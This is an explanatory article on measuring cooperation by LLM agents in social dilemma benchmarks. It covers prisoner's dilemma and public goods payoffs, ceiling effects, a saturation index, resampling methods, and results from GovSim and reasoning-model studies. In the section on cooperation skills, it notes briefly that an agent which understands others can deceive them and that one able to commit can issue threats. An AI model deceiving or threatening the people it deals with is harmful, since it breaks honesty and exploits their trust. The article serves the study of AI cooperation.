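# Ceiling effects in social dilemma benchmarks for AI agents, and how to measure cooperation beyond maximum payoff

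## What is a social dilemma, and how do benchmarks score cooperation in one?

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, yet everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all are selfish. In game theory, a game is any situation with a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A player cooperates by taking the action that helps the others but lowers its own payoff, and defects by taking the selfish action. Arms races and overfishing are social dilemmas. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), by Willis, Zhao and colleagues, gives another example, in which many AI assistants share one online service. Each can send requests as fast as it likes on behalf of its user, but if too many do so, the service slows down for everyone.

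Researchers now have AI agents play such games and score how they play. Most of these agents are large language models (LLMs), systems trained on text that can read a game's rules and reply with a move. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tests that scores different models on one scale. Once many models reach the top score, researchers can no longer use the benchmark to tell them apart, even though their strategies may be very different.

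### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known social dilemma has two players, who choose at the same time and cannot make binding agreements. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row earns more by defecting whatever Column does, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Column faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so each player ends up with 1 when both could have had 3.

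Any four payoffs give a prisoner's dilemma if exploiting a cooperator yields the most, followed in order by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and being the lone cooperator. Some definitions also require mutual cooperation to yield at least the average of the highest and lowest payoffs, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. The payoffs here meet that condition, since 3 is more than 2.5.

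A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0, but mutual cooperation is not, because a player who switches to defection rises from 3 to 5. A Pareto optimum is an outcome in which no player can be made better off without making another worse off. Every outcome except mutual defection is Pareto optimal, since both defectors would get more if they both cooperated. That includes the two outcomes in which one player gets 5 and the other gets nothing, because any change would leave the first player with less. Pareto optimality is therefore a weak guide to whether the players have cooperated.

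Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950 because they doubted that people would settle on the equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), they had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the players did not always defect. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story behind the name. Two suspects are held in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

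### Larger groups

The public goods game extends the same conflict to any number of players. Each of n players holds one unit and either keeps it or contributes it to a common pot. The organiser of the game multiplies the pot by a number k and shares the result equally among all n players, whether or not they contributed. If c players contribute, each player's payoff is

payoff = (k × c) / n, plus 1 for a player who kept the unit.

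The game is a dilemma when k lies between 1 and n, as *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* notes for the linear version. A player who contributes 1 unit gets back k/n, which is less than 1, while the group as a whole receives k, which is more than 1.

*Conducting interactive experiments online* describes an experiment in which four people started with 20 points each. The points they contributed to a shared pot were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among them. Each point contributed returns 0.4 points to the contributor, a loss of 0.6, but 1.6 points to the group, a gain of 0.6. If all four contribute everything, each finishes with 32 points, and if nobody contributes, each finishes with 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth keeps all 20 points, the pot of 60 grows to 96 and each player receives 24. The three contributors finish with 24, while the free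 rider, who shares in the pot without contributing, finishes with 44.

With two players, the public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma. Adding players while k stays the same makes contributing less attractive, because each unit's return is spread over more people. Willis and colleagues fixed k at 2 and tested groups of up to 256 agents. In the largest group, an agent gets back less than a hundredth of a unit for each unit it contributes. Although contributing nothing is the dominant strategy, human players who can contribute any fraction of what they hold usually average between 40% and 60%, according to *Action Being Character*.

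In a common-pool resource game, players harvest from a shared stock, such as a fishery or a forest, which regrows between rounds. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, each player chooses between a restrained harvest and one twice as large. If everyone shows restraint, the group removes half of a full stock and regrowth replaces all of it. If everyone takes the larger amount in the first round, the stock falls to zero and never regrows. A single greedy player doubles its harvest for that round but leaves a smaller stock for the whole group in the next. Each round's harvests therefore affect later rounds, unlike in the public goods game, where a round of low contributions doesn't change the rules or payoffs of the next one.

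### Repeated play and the shadow of the future

Players can reward or punish each other's choices only if the game is repeated. Commenting on a draft of Flood and Dresher's report on their first experiment, Nash distinguished repeated games with a known last round from those that might always continue. When the last round is known, defection dominates in that round because nothing follows it. Players who foresee this have no later cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Benchmarks can avoid this problem by leaving the end to chance. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of four social dilemmas, continues each repeated game with probability 0.8 after every round, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Game theorists call the influence of possible later rounds on a player's current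 choice the shadow of the future.

Four simple strategies recur in work on repeated games. *Always cooperate* and *always defect* each repeat one move in every round, whatever the partner does. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the game.

Whether cooperation is the better choice depends on the probability d that the game continues after each round. With the payoffs above and a partner who plays grim trigger, a player who keeps cooperating earns 3 in every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − d). A player who defects now earns 5 once and at most 1 in each later round, for an expected total of at most 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good when d is one half or more. At d = 0.8, the totals are 15 and 9. Tit-for-tat punishes less severely, so a player can alternate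 between defecting and cooperating and earn 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady cooperation earns at least as much as alternating only if d is at least two thirds.

Two selfish players who both use grim trigger are thus in a Nash equilibrium where they always cooperate, provided the game is likely enough to continue. Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the single round, players can sustain that outcome's payoffs in a repeated game with a high enough chance of continuing. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so repetition doesn't guarantee that selfish players will cooperate.

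Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, used the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a test in two computer tournaments, published in the early 1980s. He collected programs that other people had written, had them play one another and added up their points. Tit-for-tat won both times, and many readers took it for a good general rule of conduct, but that reading has not held up well. *A new preprint* (2025), a blog post on a reconstruction of Axelrod's second tournament, also describes the largest contest of this kind so far, which tit-for-tat did not win. The highest-placed entry from Axelrod's second tournament came sixteenth, and almost all the strategies ahead of it had been trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial, error and reward. A strategy's rank depends on which others have entered, and the same problem arises with language models.

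### The usual scores

Most benchmarks report one or more of four numbers. The cooperation rate is the share of moves that are cooperative. The individual payoff is what one player earns, and the group payoff is the sum over all players. Welfare efficiency is the group payoff rescaled so that 0 is the lowest total the game allows and 1 the highest:

welfare efficiency = (total − lowest total) / (highest total − lowest total).

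For one round of the prisoner's dilemma above, the scores are as follows.

| Moves | Cooperation rate | Individual payoffs | Group payoff | Welfare efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 100% | 3 and 3 | 6 | 1 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 50% | 5 and 0 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Both defect | 0% | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the middle row, one player earns nothing, but the welfare efficiency of 0.75 still sounds like a fair result. Only the individual payoffs show the inequality.

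In other games, the cooperation rate and welfare efficiency peak at different outcomes. Willis and colleagues include a collective risk dilemma, in which a group averts a disaster if enough members contribute. Consider a version with four players where two contributors are enough, everyone gains 2 if the group averts the disaster, and each player who does not contribute keeps 1. The total is highest, at 10, when exactly two players contribute. If all four do, the total falls to 8 because the extra contributions have no benefit. The total is lowest, at 3, when only one player contributes, which is too few to avert the disaster. Universal cooperation therefore has a welfare efficiency of only 0.71. The highest total in their common-pool game likewise comes from restraint in every round except the last, when everybody takes as much as possible.

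Similar-looking scores can also rest on different scales. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,535 single-round scenarios about risks from AI, reports "utilitarian accuracy", the share of cases in which models choose what maximises the total payoff. Tewolde and colleagues set 0 at the payoff from universal defection and 1 at the payoff from universal cooperation, so a model can score below 0 or above 1. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, averaged −0.13 in their unmodified single-round games. It cooperated about half the time in most of them, while the newer models it played with almost always defected, and it earned less than it would have if everyone had defected.

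GPT-4o's score came from cross-play, in which a model plays with other models or strategies. In self-play, a model plays only with copies of itself. Switching between the two can reverse a ranking. Two copies of *always cooperate* earn 3 each per round and two copies of *always defect* earn 1 each, so the cooperator ranks higher in self-play. But the defector ranks higher when the two strategies play each other, because it earns 5 per round and the cooperator earns 0.

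Self-play requires fewer runs than cross-play because each added model brings only one new pairing, instead of one with every model already in the test. It also shows what would happen if everyone used the same model. Willis and colleagues refine it by having one model write some strategies under selfish instructions and others under collective ones, then mixing the two in different proportions. But in self-play, a trusting model never meets other models that might exploit it. Cobben and colleagues, whose main results come from self-play, found that scores were 6 points lower on average in cross-play, with most of the loss among the most cooperative models. Tewolde and colleagues run every possible match-up because, they argue, an agent's performance in games of this type can only be measured relative to a population of other agents. Their scores therefore depend on the six model configurations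 they tested, and using a different six could change the ranking.

### Four meanings of "cooperation"

These scores reflect four different things that people call cooperation. Cooperation can mean an outcome, such as a high total payoff for the group, or an action, which is choosing the move marked "cooperate". It can also mean a disposition to cooperate across many situations, or the skill of bringing about mutual benefit when that is hard to do.

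Benchmarks measure outcomes through payoffs and actions through cooperation rates, but researchers have to infer an agent's dispositions and skills from these, and they can infer wrongly. For example, GT-HarmBench includes a pure coordination game, in which two players succeed if they pick the same option and neither has any reason to pick a different one. Models did well at it, but their success rate fell by an average of 10.5 percentage points when the researchers shuffled the order of the options. Part of their success had come from a habit of choosing the first option listed.

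The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this area, distinguishes skill from disposition in its calls for proposals. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* covers what a system can do, and a companion call covers what it tends to do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda for the field, divides the skills into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms and laws. An agent can have these skills without being kind. One that understands others well can also deceive them, and the foundation points out that an agent able to commit to a fair agreement can also commit to a threat.

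Researchers also differ on which disposition a benchmark should reward. GT-HarmBench leans towards unconditional cooperation. Its prisoner's dilemmas last one round, and it counts cooperation as correct whatever the other side is likely to do. This is understandable, because a developer may well want a model that advises restraint in scenarios like the one where a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. The model also has no record of its partner's conduct to respond to, since both sides move only once and at the same time.

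Others want conditional cooperation, which means cooperating with partners only as long as they cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* separates cooperativeness from pure altruism, because few people would deploy an agent that anyone can exploit. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) defines a robust agent as one that stops cooperating when it has evidence that its partner is uncooperative. *SODE* (2026), a study of social behaviour in LLM agents, treats continued cooperation after exploitation as a failure to adapt. A model that always cooperates would get a perfect score on GT-HarmBench's prisoner's dilemmas but a poor one on a measure of conditional cooperation.

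Unconditional cooperation may harm others as well as the agent that practises it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an evolutionary model in which adaptive players interacted with pre-set agents that stood in for AI. The players became less cooperative when they perceived the pre-set agents as cooperative enough. Tewolde and colleagues mention a related point from the theory of reputation, that players who always cooperate never give up payoff to punish free riders and so free-ride on those who do.

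In repeated games, the case for conditional cooperation looks like the stronger one, because an agent can respond to its partner's past moves, and an agent that ignores them invites others to exploit it. The argument is much weaker in a single round between strangers. A conditional cooperator must then choose its first move without any history, and tit-for-tat starts by cooperating.

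## What is a ceiling effect, and how can one be detected in a game benchmark?

A ceiling effect occurs when scores bunch at the top of a scale, hiding real differences between models. A floor effect is the same loss of information at the bottom of the scale. Suppose two models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat and cooperate in every round. One would stop cooperating if its partner began to defect, while the other would continue. Tit-for-tat never defects first, so both models finish with a cooperation rate of 100% and the same payoff. The test has no discriminative power for this pair, meaning that their scores differ by no more than measurement noise.

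### What a bounded scale hides

Scores near the end of a scale have little room to vary. Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz (2025), in *Under my umbrella*, calculated the limit for the rating scales that psychologists use. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is at most √(p(1 − p)), where p is the average score. This maximum is 0.5 when the average is 0.5, but only 0.1 when the average is 0.99. If the average is exactly 1, everyone has the top score and the spread is zero. A gap of a given size is easier to detect near the end of the scale because scores vary less there, but large gaps cannot occur there.

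Rankings of closely matched models are also unstable. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined the scores of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, and repeatedly re-ranked the models on random samples of the tasks. Two models had tied for first place at 79.2%, but each came first in only about 30% of the samples, while the third-placed model came first in 26%. The data could not settle the order within a leading group of thirteen models. Luck had also inflated the winning score by about 0.9 percentage points, since a first-place score usually reflects luck as well as skill. The leaders scored well below 100%, so rankings can be unstable without a ceiling, but a ceiling makes this worse by pushing scores together. *AI Cartography* (2026) compares published leaderboard positions with positions adjusted for noise. The overall order held up fairly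 well, but only one model from the top 1% remained in the top 1% after the adjustment.

Ceiling effects also weaken the correlation between a test and other measures. *Cognitive Ability and Non-Ability Trait Predictors of Academic Achievement* warns that its correlations between ability and achievement are too small because of ceiling effects, even though fewer than about 5% of the ninth-grade students had a perfect score on any one ability test. *An Exploratory Comparative Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children* reports an average of 16.6 out of 19 on an arithmetic subtest among mathematically gifted children, and gives the lack of spread as a possible reason why expected correlations did not appear. If most models score close to 100% on a cooperation benchmark, their scores may likewise fail to predict their behaviour elsewhere, even if the trait the benchmark measures matters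 there.

The simplest check is to count top scores. Health measurement researchers often say there is a ceiling effect when more than 15% of people get the highest possible score, and *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure* uses this threshold. The threshold is of little use when there are few models, because a single perfect score can exceed it. With the six configurations in CoopEval, one perfect score would be 17% of the total.

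### Saturation, stagnation and an index

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) offers a more careful test. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that seems attainable. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that level, it calls the benchmark stagnated. MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, is saturated because the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. On LiveBench, whose questions change regularly, the five best were about one percentage point apart at around 79%. That benchmark is stagnated, since about a fifth of the marks were still available and a new kind of model might pull ahead. The definition doesn't use human performance, because models can pass the human level and still differ from one another.

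To measure how tightly the top models are bunched, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the standard error of that gap, which is the typical size of a chance difference:

standard error = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here n is an effective sample size, set to the square root of the number of test items so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. The index is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. An index of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, and one of at least 0.9 as very high.

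A benchmark with 400 items has an effective sample size of 20. If the best model scores 0.99 and the fifth-best scores 0.97, the standard error of the difference is √[(0.0099 + 0.0291) / 20], or about 0.044. The gap of 0.02 is less than half the standard error, which gives an index of about 0.81. The table compares this case with two others.

| Best score | Fifth-best score | Standard error | R | Index |
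|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.044 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.141 | 2.83 | 0.0003 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

In the last row even the best models have almost completely failed, yet the index is as high as in the first row, because s(1 − s) is the same for 0.01 as for 0.99. The index therefore does not distinguish a floor from a ceiling. It does not distinguish saturation from stagnation either. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, higher than the 0.92 of MATH-500. Applying the index to social dilemmas also requires looking at the level of the scores.

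The index also depends heavily on the effective sample size. With all 400 items in the formula, scores of 0.99 and 0.97 give an R of 2.03 and an index of 0.02, which counts as low saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change to their own data, the benchmarks' ranking by saturation stayed much the same, but only 18% of them stayed in the same band out of five. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether any one of them is saturated.

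### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, none of them a social dilemma, and found high or very high saturation in 29. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, used a cruder rule and found a similar share, with at least one developer's models reaching 80% on 27 of 52 benchmarks. They also found that developers tend to stop reporting scores on a benchmark once their models do well on it.

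Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in Akhtar and colleagues' data. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five, although this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Benchmarks with more test items were less saturated, but this is partly a result of the formula, because more items reduce the standard error and so lower the index for the same scores.

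Several common safeguards made no clear difference. Benchmarks with secret test questions were about as saturated as those with public questions, though the sample included only four secret ones. Free-form answers resisted saturation no better than multiple choice, and varied questions no better than questions built from a template. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant, but they were also newer. Benchmarks made by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age. These results suggest that keeping scenarios secret or changing the cover story would not be enough to prevent saturation in a game benchmark.

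### Why games need a different calculation

The formula suits scores that average many separate right-or-wrong answers. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) extends it to seven writing benchmarks, but Akhtar and colleagues caution that other kinds of score need their own estimates of uncertainty. Game scores are a clear example of these other kinds.

Rounds within a match are correlated. Grim trigger, for example, defects in every round after its partner first defects. If a model plays 20 matches of 50 rounds each, and either cooperates throughout a match or defects throughout it, there are only 20 independent observations, and a cooperation rate of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.067. Treating the 1,000 rounds as independent would give a standard error of 0.0095, about one-seventh of the correct value. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova,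 2025) discusses the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage.

The formula s(1 − s) can also misstate the variance of payoffs, because payoffs are not proportions. It gives the variance of a result that can only be 0 or 1, which is the largest variance possible for scores between 0 and 1 with the same average. A player who earns 3 out of a possible 5 in every round has a rescaled score of 0.6 with no variance, but the formula gives 0.24. On scales that extend beyond 0 and 1, the formula can even give an impossible negative variance, as it does for GPT-4o's average of −0.13 on CoopEval.

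A model's score also depends on its partners. When two models play each other, a single match produces both scores, so the scores are not independent. Playing more matches reduces the noise within each pairing but does not show how either model would score with other partners.

Detecting a ceiling effect also requires deciding where the ceiling is. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score as a stand-in. In a game, a researcher can often calculate the true maximum, but can easily pick the wrong one. Two models that earn 3 each in the prisoner's dilemma have reached only 60% of the highest individual payoff, yet no other pair of moves would give them a higher total. A player's highest possible average per round also depends on the partner. With the payoffs used earlier and a game that is likely to continue, it is 5 against *always cooperate*, 3 against tit-for-tat and 1 against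 *always defect*. Five models that always cooperated in the four-player collective risk dilemma described earlier would seem to have stagnated at a welfare efficiency of 0.71, although their cooperation rates were already at the maximum.

### Resampling matches and partners

A better method is to treat the whole match as one observation. In a bootstrap, a researcher takes the matches played by each pair of models and randomly draws the same number from them, putting each match back before the next draw. Each match keeps all its rounds and both players' results. The researcher then recalculates every model's score and rank, and repeats the process thousands of times. If the top models' ranks often change between repetitions, or the interval for the score difference between the models originally ranked first and fifth includes zero, the benchmark cannot reliably separate the models at the top.

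This procedure estimates how much the results would change if the same models played one another again. To test whether the results would hold with different partners, the researcher has to resample the partners too. Each repetition then uses a random selection of partners and all the pairings they took part in. Every model should face the same selection, so that an easy partner raises all their scores. Xu and colleagues similarly keep all models' results on a task together when resampling ordinary benchmarks. Drawing partners is safer than drawing individual pairings, because two pairings that share a model are not independent. With only six models, the estimate will be rough however many matches they play. In a benchmark of single-round scenarios, such as GT-HarmBench, the researcher can resample scenarios instead of matches.

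However, the bootstrap fails where a ceiling effect is strongest. If a model earned the maximum in all 20 of its matches, every resample also consists of 20 perfect matches, so the estimated uncertainty is zero, as is the usual standard error. Bowyer and colleagues found that both methods give intervals that are too narrow in small samples. They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, or a Bayesian alternative. For 20 perfect matches out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. For 18 out of 20, it is 70% to 97%, so 20 matches are too few to separate the two models.

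Ties also cause a problem, because the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable for ranks when models are equally good. Xu and colleagues therefore draw fewer tasks than the benchmark contains (268 out of 500 for SWE-bench Verified), then scale the estimate back to the full number of tasks to correct the scores for luck.

### When a top score is good news

If a test is valid and measures a clearly defined skill, saturation may simply mean that models have mastered the skill, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. For example, a developer might test whether a model ever defects against a partner that has always cooperated. It would be a good result if every model passed, and the developer could still use the test to check that the next model had not become worse.

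Top scores are misleading when the test is too easy to show differences between the models, or when models reach them without the skill being tested, as when they habitually chose the first option in GT-HarmBench's coordination game. Deveci and Ataman have a similar doubt about reasoning tests, because models that do well on existing benchmarks often do worse on a new one in the same field. The new questions may be harder, or the models may have seen the old ones in training. One way to check whether top scores reflect the skill is to repeat the test with changes that should not matter to a model that has it, and see whether the scores stay high.

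### Requiring consistent answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in families of four closely related versions. Of the 18 models tested, the five best answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but they were consistently right across repeated attempts and all versions of a question on 80.5% to 92.4% of families. In a group of 12 models from three developers, all scored at least 98.5% when one success was enough, but between 18.6% and 92.4% when they had to be consistent.

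Part of this widening is arithmetic. If errors are independent, a model that is right 98% of the time gets four answers in a row right 92% of the time, and one that is right 96% of the time does so 85% of the time. The gap grows from 2 percentage points to 7, but the uncertainty grows too. The saturation index accounts for both. For the five best models, it is about 0.85 with single-attempt scores on 544 questions and about 0.48 with consistency scores on 136 families. The gap between these models grew sixfold while the standard error almost tripled, so the consistency score separates them better, but by less than the raw percentages suggest.

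Consistency scores add the most information when errors are not independent. Suppose models A and B each cooperate in 97% of rounds, in 50-round matches with a partner that always cooperates. Model A defects at random, so only about 22% of its matches contain no defection. Model B defects in every round of 3% of its matches and never in the others, so 97% of its matches contain no defection. If the partner played grim trigger instead, model A would lose the partner's cooperation in most matches, and model B would lose it in very few.

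Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts. The wide spread of scores partly reflects this choice of questions, and the failure rates do not show how often models fail in everyday use. Their questions also have right answers, whereas the best move in a repeated game depends on the partner, so the designer of a game benchmark has to decide what a model should do consistently.

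## Which social dilemma benchmarks have reached the ceiling, and which have not?

Some models have reached the ceiling on some social dilemma benchmarks, but this is not a general pattern. The clearest cases are three small models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a few larger ones in a simulated fishery. In single-round games, many newer models almost always defect, so their scores cluster near the bottom.

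### A ceiling in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (October 2026), Gao and Raffo had five small open-weight models play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. Each player earned 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector earned 4 points and the other player earned none. Gao and Raffo called the moves "blue" and "yellow" to make the models less likely to recognise the game. They told each model to maximise its total points and reply with one letter. They compared the results with an earlier experiment in which people played with the same payoffs.

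Each model played under two conditions. In one, it kept the same partner and saw the history of their play. In the other, Gao and Raffo told it that its partner would change from round to round, although its partner was always the same agent, which had no memory.

| Player | Points with the same partner | Points with "changing" partners |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 300 | 300 |
| Falcon 7B | 293 | 285 |
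| Gemma 7B | 289 | 270 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 233 |
| Phi Mini MoE | 177 | 248 |
| People (average) | 212 | 157 |

Three of the five models scored close to 300, which is what each player earns if both always cooperate. A player who always defected against a partner who always cooperated would earn 400.

The scores also show how the partners behaved. In any round, a player gets 1 point, plus 3 if the partner cooperates, minus 1 if the player itself cooperates. Over 100 rounds, this gives

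total = 100 + 3 × (partner's cooperative rounds) − (own cooperative rounds).

Qwen cooperated 100 times and earned 300, so its partner must have cooperated 100 times too. Gemma cooperated 93 times with the same partner and earned 289, which means the partner cooperated 94 times. Qwen never met a defection, so its perfect score does not show how it would respond to one.

The same formula gives the human averages. Every person in the experiment was also somebody's partner, so people and their partners cooperated at the same average rate, and the mean total is 100 plus twice that rate in percent. People cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner, which gives 212.2 points, the average that Gao and Raffo report. The average payoff therefore provides no information beyond the cooperation rate. Qwen scored higher than people only because neither Qwen nor its partner ever defected, while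 people often did.

When partners changed, people's cooperation rate fell to 28.5%, while Qwen's stayed at 100% and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%.

This is weak evidence for a ceiling. Each model played one match per condition, apparently with another copy of itself, so each score comes from a single independent observation. The models are also very small by current standards.

The same Qwen model behaved quite differently in another experiment. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) gave it 121 single-round games with different payoffs, including prisoner's dilemmas. They promised 10 euros for each point a player earned and had the model write out its reasoning before choosing. Across the games, its cooperation rates had a correlation of 0.93 with the Nash equilibrium, which in a prisoner's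 dilemma is to defect. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which change mattered most, but the model clearly doesn't cooperate in every setting.

### The GovSim fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, to test whether groups of LLM agents can preserve a shared resource. In its fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time, then learn what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. The game stops after 12 months, but the instructions don't mention a final month. Each agent is instructed to optimise its long-run income.

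The group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake without shrinking it, which is 10 tons per agent. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons while the other four take 10 each. The remaining 40 tons grow to 80, and the lake recovers fully if everyone takes only 6 tons the next month. The greedy agent has gained 10 tons and lost 4, while each of the others has lost 4. A single agent therefore gains from overfishing unless the others respond to it.

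Taking 10 tons every month gives each agent 120 tons, which the benchmark treats as the maximum. Agents that knew when the game would end could get 130 tons each by emptying the lake in the last month. Agents that empty it in the first month get 20 tons each, so even a group that fails immediately scores 17% of the benchmark's maximum.

Piatti and colleagues also wrote two versions with the same arithmetic but different stories, about sheep on a shared pasture and factories polluting a river. They ran every model five times in each version. GPT-4o did best, lasting all 12 months in 53% of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47%, GPT-4-turbo with 40%, Qwen-110B with 20% and GPT-4 with 7%. No other model lasted 12 months in any run.

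GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo reached the ceiling in the fishery, where they survived every run, but these averages don't show it. On the pasture, GPT-4-turbo failed in all five runs and GPT-4o in four. Claude 3 Opus survived in four of five runs on the pasture but in none by the river. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents have to reason about only one quantity, the fish, instead of two, such as sheep and grass.

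*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery with three runs per model and added newer models. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-weight model, lasted 12 months in every run, while the other nine models lasted two months at most. Although the three survival rates were identical, GPT-4-turbo caught 120 tons per agent and DeepSeek-V3 caught 119.4, while GPT-4o caught only 71.3, almost the same as in the original study. GPT-4o rarely or never overfished in either study, but it left about 40% of the sustainable catch in the lake. The survival rates are also uncertain with so few runs, since the 95% Wilson interval for three successes out of three is 44% to 100%.

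GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 look equal on both measures, but their results differed when Curvo and colleagues replaced one of the five copies with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model that takes too much at first. Groups with four copies of DeepSeek-V3 still lasted all 12 months, while those with four copies of GPT-4-turbo collapsed after fewer than four months on average.

Researchers have kept using GovSim in 2026, but mostly in altered forms, so it is unclear whether today's strongest models have saturated the original. *Kant-Q* (2026) reports that simple learning programs, which store their choices in a table and use no language, can be trained to catch the full 120 tons each. A maximum score in the fishery therefore doesn't require negotiation or an LLM. In another configuration, such programs averaged 113 tons but shared the catch unequally and overfished in 16% of their monthly choices.

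The other studies from 2026 use language models. *Social Priors* (2026) keeps the five-agent fishery but tests models after extra training meant to make them more or less social. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) changes the rules and tests small recent models. One version lasted the full 12 rounds with Qwen 3.5 Flash, but only 7 with GPT-5.4 Mini and 3.4 with GPT-5.4 Nano, so not every model reaches the ceiling in the modified game. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) is closest to the original, with baseline runs that add nothing to the instructions. However, the strongest model it tests is GPT-4.1, which is well behind the current frontier.

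Frontier models have probably reached the ceiling in the original fishery, because two older models had already come within one ton of the maximum by 2025. But in some games, newer models do not cooperate more than older ones.

### Reasoning models near the floor

A reasoning model is an LLM trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same four developers. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player has 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the partner, who receives double. Their public goods game has four players with 100 points each and a multiplier of 2. Both games last one round. They gave the models the rules but no goal, and told them that everything else, including any future interaction, was uncertain. Each model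 played each game 100 times.

| Model | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 96% | 93% |

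In the prisoner's dilemma, four models cooperated at least 95% of the time and the other four at most 16%. This test separates the two groups very well but barely distinguishes between models within each group. A benchmark can have both a ceiling and a floor, and the average cooperation rate, 51% here, conceals this.

In every pair, the reasoning model cooperated less, but reasoning can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, defected 97% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating with its reasoning switched on.

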